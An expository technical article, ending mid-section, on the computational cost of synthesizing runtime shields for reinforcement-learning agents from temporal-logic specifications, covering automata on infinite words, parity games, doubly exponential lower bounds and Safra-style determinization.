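# The computational cost of synthesizing shields for omega-regular objectives

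## What does a shield for a temporal objective do, and how is one built?

A shield is a component that restricts or overrides an agent's actions at run time so that a formal specification holds. The agent is usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring a high cumulative reward. Reward alone cannot guarantee that the agent avoids harm, because an exploring agent will sometimes try dangerous actions and penalties only make them rarer. Engineers therefore compute a shield before deployment from a specification of the permitted behaviour and a model of how the environment can respond, and attach it to the agent from outside. Bloem and others proposed the idea in 2015 for reactive systems, which are programs that interact with their surroundings indefinitely. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues,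 2017) applied it to learning agents.

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defines a pre-shield as a function from states to sets of actions. Before each step, the agent receives the set of admissible actions and picks one. A post-shield is a function from a state and a proposed action to an action. It keeps the proposed action if it is admissible and replaces it otherwise. Pre-shielding needs a learning algorithm that accepts a mask over its actions, whereas post-shielding works with any agent, including one that has already been trained. During training, however, a post-shield's replacements can distort the link between an action and its reward. To reduce this distortion, Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranking of actions, from which the shield takes the first admissible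 one.

### Safety, liveness and the warehouse robot

The running example is a robot that shares a warehouse floor of 10 by 10 cells with a walking person. The robot must visit stations A and B infinitely often and never be in the same cell as the person.

"Never share a cell with the person" is a safety property, meaning that something bad must never happen. Any violation shows up after finitely many steps, in this case when the robot collides with the person. "Visit A infinitely often" is a liveness property, meaning that something good must eventually happen, in this case again and again. No finite record can refute it, since a robot that has not visited A for a year may still go there tomorrow. Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. For a delivery drone, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) classifies "eventually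 reach the destination" as liveness and "reach the target within 30 minutes" as safety.

Most shields enforce only safety. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) presents a post-shield that also enforces liveness. It attributes the scarcity of such shields partly to liveness being observable only in the infinite limit. An agent can choose harmless actions forever and never reach A, so a list of safe actions is not enough.

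Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the usual language for writing such requirements down. An LTL formula describes an infinite sequence of moments, at each of which some basic statements are true and others false. For the warehouse these are *a* (the robot is at A), *b* (the robot is at B) and *c* (robot and person share a cell). Besides "and", "or" and "not", the logic has four temporal operators:

- X p: p holds at the next moment.
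- G p: p holds now and at every later moment ("always").
- F p: p holds now or at some later moment ("eventually").
- p U q: q holds at some moment, and p holds at every moment until then.

The operators nest, and the order matters. G F a means that at every moment a visit to A still lies ahead, so that A recurs infinitely often. F G a means that from some moment on the robot never leaves A. The whole warehouse task is

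G ¬c ∧ G F a ∧ G F b

which comes to eleven symbols.

### Automata that read infinite sequences

Computing with such a formula requires an automaton on infinite words, which has finitely many states and updates its state as it reads each moment of the sequence, or word. Because the word never ends, a run has no last state, so acceptance depends on which states recur. Under Büchi acceptance, some states are designated as accepting, and the automaton accepts a word if some run on it visits accepting states infinitely often.

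Three states are enough for the liveness part of the warehouse task. The automaton stays in the state "waiting for A" until *a* holds, then moves to "waiting for B". When *b* holds, it moves to an accepting state, "round complete", which has the same outgoing transitions as "waiting for A". A run visits "round complete" infinitely often exactly when the robot keeps visiting both stations. If a collision occurs, the automaton moves to a fourth state, which it can never leave.

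This automaton is deterministic, so each word has one run. A nondeterministic Büchi automaton may also guess its next state, and some formulas need this. For F G a, it can guess when the robot has parked at A for good and move to an accepting state that it can keep only while *a* continues to hold. No deterministic Büchi automaton recognises this objective, but a deterministic automaton with a richer acceptance condition, called parity, can. Each state has a number, its priority, and the automaton accepts if the highest priority seen infinitely often is even. Two states are enough for F G a, one with priority 2 for moments at A and one with priority 3 for moments elsewhere. If the robot leaves A infinitely often, 3 recurs and the automaton rejects. Büchi acceptance is the special case with priorities 1 and 2.

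An omega-regular objective is a set of infinite behaviours that some nondeterministic Büchi automaton recognises. Deterministic parity automata recognise the same class, and every LTL formula defines an objective in it.

### Playing against the environment

An automaton determines whether a completed behaviour was acceptable, but a shield has to act while the behaviour unfolds, and the environment controls part of that behaviour. This problem can be modelled as a two-player game on a graph. *Games on Graphs* (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definitions. Each vertex belongs to one of two players, called Even and Odd here. Even acts for the robot and Odd acts for the environment. The owner of the current vertex chooses an outgoing edge, the play moves along it to the next vertex, and this continues forever. In a parity game, the vertices or edges have numbers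 called priorities, and Even wins if the highest priority seen infinitely often is even. For example, Even wins a play with priorities 7, 5, 3, 6, 3, 6, 3, 6 and so on, because 7 occurs only finitely often and 6 is the highest priority that keeps recurring.

A strategy fixes a player's choices, and it is winning from a vertex if the player who follows it from there wins whatever the opponent does. A player's winning region is the set of vertices from which that player has a winning strategy. Bertrand and colleagues prove two facts about parity games that make shields practical. Every vertex lies in one of the two players' winning regions, and the winner can always use a positional strategy, which depends only on the current vertex.

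In the warehouse, each vertex of the environment model records the robot's cell, the person's cell and whose turn it is. With 100 robot cells, 100 person cells and 2 turns, there are 20,000 vertices. If the mover can stay put or step one cell north, south, east or west unless a wall blocks the way, the graph has 92,000 edges.

Treating the person as an opponent means deliberately assuming the worst case. Reinforcement learning normally models the world as a Markov decision process, in which the agent chooses actions and chance picks the next state with fixed probabilities. The agent does not know these probabilities and must learn by trial what its actions lead to. Koenighofer and colleagues turn such a process into a game by dropping the probabilities and letting an adversary choose among the possible outcomes. The resulting guarantee holds however the person walks. When no shield can guarantee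 this much, a designer whose model includes the probabilities can use them instead. Pranger and Könighofer compute, for each action, the lowest probability of a later violation that the agent can achieve after taking it, and allow the action if this probability is below a chosen threshold.

In the warehouse, a person who stands on A forever defeats every strategy for visiting A, so the eleven-symbol formula is unachievable if the person's movements are unrestricted. The designer has to add an assumption, such as that the person does not block a station forever, or make the goal conditional. *Shield Synthesis for AI* (Könighofer, 2019) gives an example of a conditional goal: visit R and S infinitely often, go to C if S is blocked, and resume the round once S is free. Either change lengthens the formula but leaves the number of positions at 20,000.

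### From formula to shield in five steps

The general method, reactive synthesis, computes a controller that satisfies a specification whatever the environment does. For a shield it runs as follows.

1. *Translate* the formula into a nondeterministic Büchi automaton. The size parameter is the length of the formula.
2. *Determinize* that automaton, producing a deterministic parity automaton. The cost depends on the number of states going in. Two numbers describe the result: its states and its priorities.
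3. *Combine* the deterministic automaton with the environment model. Each position of this product game pairs a model state with an automaton state, so the number of model states enters here as a factor. As *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) notes, the product of a game graph with a deterministic parity automaton is always a game with a parity objective, which makes parity the common form for all omega-regular objectives.
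4. *Solve* the parity game, that is, find the winning region and a winning strategy. The parameters are the vertices and edges of the product and the number of priorities.
5. *Extract* the shield. A single winning strategy would dictate every move and leave nothing to learn, so this step has to turn the solution into a rule that permits as many actions as possible.

Determinism matters in step 3 because the players choose their moves during the game. A nondeterministic automaton could take a transition that leads to acceptance only if the robot stays parked for good, and the person could then make a move that forces the robot away.

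### Why a safety shield is cheap

Most of this work is unnecessary for a pure safety specification. The designer can write the automaton by hand, which removes the first two steps. For example, the automaton for "never share a cell with the person" needs one state plus an error state, so the product is essentially the environment model. The game is a safety game, which Even wins by never entering an unsafe position, and a single attractor computation solves it.

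The attractor of a target set for a player is the set of positions from which that player can force the play into the target set. Here the player is the environment and the target set is the unsafe positions. The computation works backwards from the target set. It repeatedly adds every position where it is the environment's turn and some edge leads into the set built so far, and every position where it is the robot's turn and all edges lead into that set, until nothing changes. The remaining positions form the robot's winning region, because at each of its turns there the robot has a move that stays in the region, and the environment has no move that leaves it.

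The warehouse computation is small enough to follow by hand. There are 200 unsafe positions, because the robot and the person can share any of the 100 cells with either of them to move. The first round adds the 360 positions where it is the person's turn and the robot is in an adjacent cell, since the person can step onto it. The second round would add positions where it is the robot's turn and every move loses, but there are none. Even with the person beside it, the robot has at least one other neighbouring cell, and on a square grid that cell is two steps from the person. The computation therefore stops with 560 lost positions and 19,440 winning ones. The resulting shield only has to prevent the robot from ending a move in the person's cell or in a cell beside it.

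The attractor usually reaches further back. Alshiekh and colleagues shield the inflow valve of a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds, and inflow is at most 2 litres per second. Their shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, a limit that is not in the specification but comes from solving the game. The limit is 93 because three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres, and the highest safe level is 99.

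An implementation can avoid rescanning the graph in every round by keeping, for each position where the robot moves, a count of the edges already known to lead into the attractor. It adds the position to the attractor once the count includes all of the position's outgoing edges. This processes each edge only once, so the running time is linear in the number of edges (92,000 for the warehouse). The pre-shield then lists, for each winning position, the actions that stay in the winning region. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield is also minimally interfering with respect to its model, meaning that it blocks an action only if the environment could force a violation afterwards.

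Their measured times fit the bound. On a 2014-era desktop processor, synthesizing a shield took 0.6 seconds for a 15 by 9 grid with a moving opponent and 2 seconds for a 9 by 9 grid with walls and bombs. The water tank, whose product game has 602 states, took less than a second. These were small models with short specifications. If the real environment does something that the model excludes, the construction counts the play as a win for the system, and the shield guarantees nothing from then on.

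Recurring goals take more computation than safety goals, even without counting the construction of any automaton. To solve a Büchi game, one computes Even's attractor to the accepting positions, discards the positions from which Odd can force the play out of that attractor, and repeats on what is left. Each pass takes time linear in the number of edges, m, and there may be as many passes as vertices, n, so the bound is m · n. On a graph of the warehouse's size, that is 1.84 billion elementary steps in the worst case, against 92,000 for safety. The classical recursive algorithm for parity games has the bound m · n^(d−1), where d is the number of priorities. With four priorities on the same graph, this is about 7 × 10^17.

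### How fast the bounds grow

Four growth rates recur in the analysis of the five steps. Evaluating them all at n = 20, with logarithms to base 2, makes them easier to compare.

| Rate | Expression | Value at n = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial (here cubic) | n^3 | 8,000 |
| Quasi-polynomial | n^(log n) | about 420,000 |
| Exponential | 2^n | 1,048,576 |
| Doubly exponential | 2^(2^n) | a number with over 315,000 digits |

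At this size the quasi-polynomial value is within a factor of three of the exponential one, but at n = 100 the quasi-polynomial value is about 2 × 10^13 and the exponential one about 10^30. The value in the last row already has 78 digits at n = 8 and is beyond any computer at n = 20.

However, n stands for different things in different steps. In the quasi-polynomial bounds for parity games, n is the number of vertices in the game, which is in the tens of thousands even for the warehouse. In the doubly exponential bound for synthesis from full LTL, n is the length of the formula, and a specification of twenty symbols is ordinary. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall et al., 2025) cites the doubly exponential bound as its reason for using GR(1) instead of full LTL. GR(1) is a fragment of LTL with recurring assumptions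 and recurring goals, and synthesis for it takes polynomial time in the size of the game graph.

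## Why does synthesis from full temporal logic take doubly exponential time?

The doubly exponential bound dates to *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module* (Pnueli and Rosner, 1989). The paper considers formulas whose basic statements are either inputs, which the environment sets at each moment, or outputs, which the controller sets. Its algorithm decides whether some controller satisfies the formula for every sequence of inputs, and constructs one if it exists. The problem of deciding whether such a controller exists is called realizability.

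Realizability for LTL is complete for 2EXPTIME, the class of problems that some algorithm solves in at most 2^(2^p(n)) steps, where n is the input length and p is a polynomial. This means that doubly exponential time is enough to solve it, and that every other problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time. In *Deterministic Generators and Games for Ltl Fragments*, Alur and La Torre credit the result to the 1989 paper and Rosner's 1992 work. According to the handbook chapter *Graph Games and Reactive Synthesis*, the result discouraged researchers for several decades. Yet it improved on synthesis from the older logic S1S, whose running time exceeds every tower of exponentials of fixed height.

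### The two exponentials in the upper bound

Both exponentials arise before game solving begins. The first comes from translating the formula into a nondeterministic Büchi automaton, whose states record which subformulas the rest of the word must satisfy. A formula of length n has at most n subformulas, so there are at most 2^n combinations, and the standard construction needs 2^O(n) states, where O(n) means at most a constant multiple of n.

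The second exponential comes from determinization. A deterministic automaton must keep track of every state that the nondeterministic automaton could have reached, along with some information about their history. *From Linear Time to Branching Time* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2005) states that a Büchi automaton with m states becomes a deterministic parity automaton with 2^O(m log m) states and about m priorities. If m is 2^n, the number of states is 2^O(n · 2^n), which is doubly exponential in n, and the number of priorities is exponential in n.

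With all constants set to 1, these bounds allow 2,048 states after translation for the warehouse formula of eleven symbols, and 2^22,528 states, a number with 6,782 digits, after determinization. A designer would draw the automaton by hand with four states.

The remaining step is to solve a parity game on the product. The classical recursive algorithm takes time roughly equal to the number of vertices raised to the power of the number of priorities. This is still doubly exponential when there are exponentially many priorities, because raising 2^(2^n) to the power 2^n gives 2^(2^n · 2^n), or 2^(2^(2n)). A faster algorithm can reduce the factor in the top exponent and the power to which the size of the environment model is raised, but it still takes doubly exponential time because the game itself is already doubly exponential in size.

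### A controller that has to remember a set of words

One family of specifications shows that even a cleverer construction than the one used for the upper bound cannot always keep the automaton small.

Suppose a terminal in the warehouse announces the codes of the parcels that may leave the building. Each code is a word of n bits, which the environment sends bit by bit after a separator, #. The environment can send any number of codes in any order. At some point it sends the marker $, followed by the code of a parcel that has just arrived at the gate. At the next moment the controller must open the gate if that code was announced earlier, and keep it shut otherwise.

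LTL can express the comparison briefly. Kupferman and Vardi use the following formula, in which Xⁱ stands for i copies of X and the large ∧ joins one condition for each i from 1 to n:

F ( # ∧ ⋀ᵢ ( (Xⁱ 0 ∧ G($ → Xⁱ 0)) ∨ (Xⁱ 1 ∧ G($ → Xⁱ 1)) ) )

The formula holds if there is a # such that, for each i, the i-th bit after it equals the i-th bit after $. A further condition ensures that $ occurs only once and that no bits follow the last code, so the matching # must come before $. Not counting brackets, the comparison formula has 2n² + 16n + 2 symbols.

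The environment can announce a set of codes S in one play and a different set T in another. If the controller is in the same memory state after both announcements, the environment can send $ and a code that belongs to only one of the two sets. The controller reacts the same way in both plays, so its reaction is wrong in one of them. Each set of codes therefore needs its own memory state. Each of the 2^n codes is either in a set or not, so there are 2^(2^n) sets.

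| n | Symbols in the comparison formula | Possible codes | Memory states needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 68 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 98 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 132 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 |
| 6 | 170 | 64 | about 1.8 × 10^19 |

When n increases from 3 to 5, the formula roughly doubles in length, while the memory grows from 256 states to about 4.3 billion.

The same argument applies to a deterministic automaton that recognises the property. Kupferman and Vardi observe that it holds for any acceptance condition, including parity. A good-for-games automaton need not be deterministic, but some strategy must be able to resolve its guesses without knowing the future. *How Deterministic are Good-For-Games Automata?* (2017) proves that the translation from LTL remains doubly exponential for these automata. *From LTL to COCOA without Detours* (2024) proves the same for COCOA, a model that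 represents a property as a chain of automata.

Because the comparison formula has quadratic length, a formula of length ℓ in this family needs only about 2^(2^√(ℓ/2)) states, which leaves a gap below the upper bound. Kupferman and Rosenberg (2011), in *The Blow-Up in Translating LTL to Deterministic Automata*, closed the gap with shorter formulas, whose lower bound matches the upper bound up to the constant in the top exponent. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)* (2026) also gives formulas of linear length whose deterministic automata need at least 2^(2^n) states.

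The growth appears at very small sizes. Tourneur and Duret-Lutz (2017) implemented the three formula families of Kupferman and Rosenberg in Spot, a software library for automata on infinite words, after correcting small errors in two of them. They computed the smallest deterministic Büchi automaton for each formula. The three automata had 12 to 19 states for n = 1, 82 to 147 for n = 2, and 2,240 to 6,206 for n = 3. Those for n = 3 took between 2.3 and 55 seconds to compute, and at n = 4 the computation ran out of memory.

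### A safety property is enough

The gate rule is a safety property, because a wrong decision is visible n + 1 moments after the marker, and if the marker never comes, the controller has nothing to decide. Liveness therefore does not cause the double exponential. *How Deterministic are Good-For-Games Automata?* makes the same observation about the language used in an earlier proof of the lower bound, where a finite prefix is enough to establish either violation or satisfaction.

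This is compatible with the small amount of computation needed for the grid world and water tank safety shields, whose specifications had small automata. When synthesis starts from a formula, the automaton may already be doubly exponential in the formula's length before the game begins. *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* (2017) reduces the computation in practice by encoding states as bit strings instead of listing them, and it outperformed general LTL synthesis tools in experiments. According to the paper, this encoding cannot avoid the doubly exponential worst case.

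Papers disagree about whether synthesis takes doubly exponential time for Safety LTL, the fragment without "until" in which negation applies only to basic statements. Arteche and Hermo (2021) argue in *On the Complexity of Realizability for Safety LTL and Related Subfragments* that realizability for this fragment is only EXPTIME-complete, and so solvable in singly exponential time. *Symbolic Solution of Emerson-Lei Games for Reactive Synthesis* (2023) describes the doubly exponential worst case for safety LTL as unavoidable. Both claims cannot be true, because the two complexity classes provably differ.

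The gate rule is evidence against the lower figure. It can be written in Safety LTL at quadratic length by replacing "until" with "weak until", which does not require the awaited event to happen. Arteche and Hermo reduce every Safety LTL formula to one in which X is the only temporal operator inside a single G. In a game for such a formula, a player needs to remember only a bounded number of recent moments, so exponentially many memory states are enough, but the gate controller needs doubly exponentially many. A controller for the reduced formula therefore does not always work for the original, as a synthesis method would require.

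The complexity of realizability for a fragment of linear temporal logic depends on how the fragment expresses properties as well as which properties it can express. Artale, Geatti and colleagues (2023), in *Complexity of Safety and coSafety Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic*, found fragments with the same expressive power whose realizability problems range from EXPTIME-complete to 2EXPTIME-complete.

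### From memory to running time

Any method that lists a controller's memory states needs at least as many steps as there are states, but a controller doesn't have to be written as a list. The gate controller can be a short program that maintains a table with one bit for each possible code. For n = 5, the table has only 32 bits, although it has 4.3 billion possible contents.

*Synthesis of Succinct Systems* (2012) shows that if every realizable formula has a controller of this kind, in the form of a Turing machine of at most exponential size, then the problems solvable in exponential space are the same as those solvable in doubly exponential time, which complexity theorists do not expect. The paper also shows that if small circuits can solve every problem in EXPTIME, which is equally unexpected, then such controllers always exist and respond to every input after an exponential number of steps.

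The size of the controller thus leaves the running time open, so the lower bound on time needs a separate argument, which uses alternating Turing machines. An ordinary Turing machine has a tape of cells, each holding a symbol, and a head that reads and rewrites one cell at a time. In an alternating machine, two players choose the machine's moves. The existential player tries to make the machine accept its input, and the universal player tries to make it reject. The machine accepts if the existential player has a winning strategy. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer showed in 1981 that alternating machines with exponentially many tape cells solve exactly the problems in 2EXPTIME. Expressing the computation of such a machine as a synthesis problem is therefore enough to prove the lower bound.

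In the reduction, the controller plays the existential player and the environment plays the universal player. After every move, the controller must write out the whole configuration, which consists of the contents of all 2^n cells, the head position and the machine's state. It does so cell by cell, giving each cell's n-bit address and then its symbol. The specification must rule out cheating but stay short. With n = 20 there are more than a million cells, so it cannot contain a separate condition for each.

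A formula of polynomial length can check that the address increases by one from each cell to the next, because adding one to a binary number changes a bit exactly when all lower bits are 1. To check the symbols, the environment may flag a cell immediately after the controller writes it. The formula then requires that the flagged symbol follow correctly from the cell with the same address in the previous configuration and that cell's two neighbours. These three cells are enough because a Turing machine changes its tape only near the head. The formula identifies them by comparing addresses bit by bit, as the gate formula compares codes.

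One challenge is enough because the controller commits to every symbol before it learns whether the environment will flag it. If the controller's strategy ever writes a wrong symbol, the environment flags that cell in some play, and a winning strategy has to win every play. To win, the controller therefore has to simulate the machine correctly, and it can win if and only if the machine accepts.

The resulting lower bound does not depend on any unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP. By the time hierarchy theorem, some problems solvable in doubly exponential time have no singly exponential algorithm. Since all of these problems reduce to LTL synthesis, there is a constant c > 0 such that every synthesis algorithm takes at least 2^(2^(n^c)) steps on infinitely many formulas. The bound applies even to methods that never build a deterministic automaton or a parity game. A polynomial-time algorithm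 for parity games could not remove the double exponential either, since it would contradict the theorem if the games were always small.

### Why checking is cheaper than synthesis

Satisfiability and model checking for LTL are much easier than synthesis. Satisfiability means deciding whether some infinite word makes a formula true, and model checking means deciding whether all behaviours of a given system do. Both problems are PSPACE-complete, as Alur and La Torre recall, so they can be solved with memory polynomial in the size of the input, and therefore in at most exponential time.

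Satisfiability and model checking do not require determinization. To test satisfiability, an algorithm searches for a single accepted word and can choose the automaton's guesses along with the word. It can generate the exponentially many states one at a time and needs to store only a few of them, each described by about n bits. Model checking works the same way on the negated formula, except that the search is limited to words the system can produce, and an accepted word is a counterexample. In synthesis, by contrast, the environment picks part of the word after the controller has moved. Arteche and Hermo give a small example with input p and output q: q ∧ G(X p ↔ q). A word that satisfies this formula is easy to write down, but no controller can guarantee it, because the controller would have to predict the next value of p.

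Replacing the hostile environment with chance does not lower the cost when a controller also makes choices, as Courcoubetis and Yannakakis showed in 1995 in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*. They studied whether a Markov decision process satisfies an LTL formula with probability 1 under every scheduler, where a scheduler is a rule for making the process's free choices. Negating the formula turns this into the control problem of deciding whether some scheduler makes a given formula true with positive probability. This problem is complete for doubly exponential time.

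Their proof again simulates an alternating machine. The scheduler writes out the configurations, and coin flips determine the universal player's moves. After each configuration, further coin flips pick the address of one cell, and the scheduler has to reproduce the symbol it wrote there. One test will probably miss a single error among 2^n cells, but the formula requires the scheduler to repeat the entire simulation infinitely often. If the machine rejects its input, then with probability 1 some test eventually exposes an error or the random moves lead to a rejecting configuration, and the scheduler fails. If the machine accepts, a scheduler that makes no errors succeeds every time.

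| Problem | Who makes the choices | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | one searcher | PSPACE-complete |
| Model checking | one searcher | PSPACE-complete |
| Markov chain satisfies the formula with probability 1 | chance alone | PSPACE-complete |
| Control of a Markov decision process | controller and chance | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Synthesis | controller and opponent | 2EXPTIME-complete |

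The third row is also a result of Courcoubetis and Yannakakis. The jump occurs when a controller has to make choices before it knows what someone or something else will do. A designer who builds a probabilistic shield from known transition probabilities therefore faces the same worst case if the specification language is full LTL.

The lower bound for synthesis is higher than the one for model checking, and it also rules out a polynomial-time algorithm unconditionally. PSPACE-completeness rules one out for model checking only if P and PSPACE are different classes.

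### The formula is expensive and the model is not

For games on a given graph, Alur and La Torre state the complexity as polynomial in the size of the graph and doubly exponential in the length of the formula. For Markov decision processes, the algorithm of Courcoubetis and Yannakakis takes time quadratic in the size of the model. They add that programs tend to be large and specifications short, so it is better for the running time to grow faster with the specification than with the program.

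In the warehouse example, doubling the side of the floor from 10 to 20 cells raises the number of positions from 20,000 to 320,000, a factor of 16, while the automaton keeps its four states. A quadratic algorithm would take 256 times as long. For the gate rule, lengthening the codes from four bits to five adds 34 symbols to the comparison formula but multiplies the number of memory states by 65,536.

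Where the designer puts information about the environment therefore affects the synthesis time. Pnueli and Rosner's problem has no separate model, so the formula has to contain everything known about the environment. A shield designer can supply a graph instead. Writing the warehouse floor plan in LTL would take at least one condition for each of the hundred cells, listing the cells that the mover can reach next. These conditions would all add to the length of the formula, and synthesis time grows doubly exponentially with that length. As a graph, the same floor plan contributes only a polynomial factor. A graph of possible moves cannot express a long-run assumption such as "the person does not block a station forever", because the assumption does not restrict single steps. It has to stay in the formula or in the winning condition.

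### Are the hard formulas artificial?

People don't write shield specifications that simulate Turing machines, and most specifications are much easier to handle than the worst case. Kupferman and Vardi remark that many LTL formulas used in practice have linear-size equivalents in the alternation-free mu-calculus, which has efficient algorithms. The actual figure for the warehouse task has over six thousand fewer digits than its bound.

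Yet a formula does not have to look contrived to cause the blow-up. Alur and La Torre consider

F ( (p₁ ∨ F q₁) ∧ (p₂ ∨ F q₂) ∧ … ∧ (pₙ ∨ F qₙ) )

If pᵢ means that parcel i is on the shelf and qᵢ that a customer receives it, the formula requires a moment at which each parcel is either on the shelf or will still reach its customer. The formula contains no long chains of X and no encoded addresses. At each moment, the parcels missing from the shelf form the set that would still have to be delivered. Which moment meets the requirement depends on later deliveries, so a deterministic automaton has to keep track of a whole collection of such sets. Alur and La Torre count the collections whose sets all have size n/2 and prove that each collection needs its own state. For n = 8 there are 70 sets of four parcels, so a formula of 40 symbols needs at least 2^70 states, or about 10^21.

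This example also shows that a huge automaton does not always mean a hard problem. Alur and La Torre report that games with objectives of this form need only polynomial space, so they can be solved in singly exponential time. The standard method, which builds a deterministic automaton, can take doubly exponential time on the same games. The Turing machine reduction rules out a singly exponential method for LTL as a whole, but not for every formula with a large automaton.

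The gate rule is an ordinary requirement too, and no controller that receives only the stream of codes can enforce it with fewer memory states. The shield can avoid these states if a database outside the game stores the list of announced codes and gives the shield a single input, "announced", when a parcel arrives. The rule becomes G(open → announced), with a second implication if the gate must also open for every announced parcel, and its automaton needs one state plus an error state. The guarantee then depends on the database being correct, which the synthesis no longer checks. Moving the list into the environment model instead would not help, since the model would need a state for every possible list.

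## What does it cost to make the automaton deterministic?

With a nondeterministic Büchi automaton, player Even can lose a game in which every play satisfies the objective. One example again uses F G a, the objective of eventually parking at A for good. The robot starts at A, and the person may make it step aside once, at any moment, after which it returns to A and stays there. Every play of this game therefore satisfies F G a.

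The nondeterministic automaton has two states, p and q. It starts in p, and after any input it may stay there or move to the accepting state q, where the run ends as soon as *a* fails. If Even chooses the automaton's moves as well as the robot's, Even loses the product game. If Even moves to q before the robot has stepped aside, the person makes the robot step aside and the run ends. If Even waits in p, the person waits too, and the automaton never reaches q.

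A deterministic automaton leaves Even no such choice. Piterman (2007) explains in *From Nondeterministic Büchi and Streett Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata* that the automaton can follow the game step by step and monitor the goal.

### Why a set of states is not enough

Determinization is simple for automata on finite words. The subset construction builds a deterministic automaton that tracks the set of states the nondeterministic automaton could currently be in, and accepts if this set contains an accepting state when the word ends. If the nondeterministic automaton has n states, the deterministic one has at most 2^n.

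The same construction fails on F G a. After any first input, the automaton can be in p or q, so the set is {p, q}, and every later input leaves it unchanged. A robot that never leaves A and a robot that never visits A produce the same sequence of sets, so no acceptance condition on the sets can distinguish them.

The missing information is which run is in q. If the robot stays at A, one run can remain in q forever. If the robot never visits A, a new run enters q at every step and ends at the next. The deterministic automaton has to track whether the runs now in q have been there before. McNaughton gave the first construction that does this in 1966, with a doubly exponential blowup. According to *Profile Trees for Büchi Word Automata, with Application to Determinization* (2013), Safra's 1988 construction reduced the blowup to a single exponential.

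### Safra's trees, step by step

Each state of Safra's deterministic automaton is a tree whose nodes are labeled with sets of states of the original nondeterministic automaton. The root's label is the set from the ordinary subset construction. A child's label contains states reached by runs that have recently visited an accepting state. Siblings have disjoint labels, and each node's label contains at least one state that is in none of its children's labels. A tree therefore has at most n nodes if the original automaton has n states.

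When the automaton reads an input, it transforms the tree as follows:

1. Replace every label with the set of its successors.
2. If a label contains accepting states, give the node a new youngest child with those states as its label.
3. If a state occurs in two siblings, delete it from the younger one and that node's descendants.
4. Remove every node whose label is empty.
5. If the labels of a node's children together equal the node's own label, remove all its descendants and mark the node.

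Two bookkeeping steps record which node names are free and give names to the new nodes.

A mark means that every run the node follows has visited an accepting state since the previous mark. The automaton accepts if some node is marked infinitely often and removed only finitely often. The run segments between marks then form one infinite run that visits accepting states infinitely often.

For F G a, the initial tree has a single node, 1, labeled {p}. The first input changes this label to {p, q}. Since q is accepting, node 1 gets a child, node 2, labeled {q}. The next step depends on whether the robot is at A.

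If it is at A, the labels stay {p, q} and {q} after step 1. Step 2 gives each node a new child with label {q}. The new child of node 1 is a younger sibling of node 2, so step 3 empties its label and step 4 removes it. The new child of node 2 has the same label as node 2, so step 5 removes that child and marks node 2.

If the robot is elsewhere, q has no successor and node 2 becomes empty. Node 1 keeps the label {p, q}, because p leads to both states, and gets a new child with label {q}. Step 4 removes the old node 2, and the new child takes over its name.

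Both cases end in the same tree, but one marks node 2 and the other removes it. If the robot eventually stays at A forever, the removals stop and the marks continue, so the automaton accepts. If the robot leaves A infinitely often, the removals never stop. Node 1 is never marked, because p never appears in a child. The automaton has three states: the initial tree and two versions of the second tree, one for when node 2 is marked and one for when it is removed.

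### From trees to priorities

Safra's acceptance condition is a Rabin condition, which consists of pairs of sets, one good and one bad. A run is accepting if, for at least one pair, it visits the good set infinitely often and the bad set only finitely often. Each node name contributes a pair, with its marks as the good events and its removals as the bad ones.

Piterman's version, first published in 2006, produces a parity automaton instead by changing how nodes are named. Names are consecutive numbers, and older nodes have smaller ones. When a node disappears, nodes with larger names are renumbered to close the gap. The name of a node that survives forever can decrease only finitely often, so it eventually stops changing. The priority at each step then depends only on the smallest name affected and whether its node was marked or removed, with events at smaller names taking precedence.

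In Piterman's paper, the lowest recurring priority decides the winner. Reversing the order makes the highest one decide instead. In the example, removing node 2 then gets priority 3 and marking it gets priority 2, the same priorities as in the two-state automaton a designer would draw for F G a.

The size bound comes from counting the trees. Every parent has a smaller name than its children, so there are at most (n − 1)! ways to connect n nodes. There are n^n ways to assign each of the n states to the lowest node that contains it, and 2n possible values for the latest event. Multiplying these gives at most 2 · n^n · n! states, and the automaton has 2n priorities. Safra's original trees allow 12^n · n^(2n) states.

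Schewe later tightened the bound to O(n! · (n − 1)!) states, again with 2n priorities. *Optimal Transformations of Muller Conditions* (2020) also reports a matching lower bound. For every n, there is a Büchi automaton with n states on which Schewe's construction produces fewer than 1.5 times as many states as the smallest equivalent parity automaton. Piterman had cited only Michel's older lower bound of n!.

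| States of the Büchi automaton | Safra | Piterman | Schewe (constant set to 1) | Michel's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 million | 324 | 12 | 6 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^12 | 750,000 | 2,880 | 120 |
| 10 | 6 × 10^30 | 7 × 10^16 | 1.3 × 10^12 | 3.6 million |

The number of priorities cannot stay constant either. Piterman considers infinite sequences of numbers from 1 to k in which the lowest number that appears infinitely often is even. A Büchi automaton with k states recognises these sequences, but a deterministic parity automaton needs k priorities.

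These are worst cases, and an implementation generates only the trees that some input sequence can produce. For F G a, it generates three trees, although Safra's bound for a two-state automaton is 2,304.

### Why the trees are hard to store compactly

Tools often handle large sets of states symbolically. They encode each state as a string of bits and represent sets and transition relations as Boolean functions, for instance in binary decision diagrams, which store repeated parts of a function only once. The subset construction fits this scheme well because it needs one bit for each state of the nondeterministic automaton, and the new value of a bit depends only on the bits of that state's predecessors.

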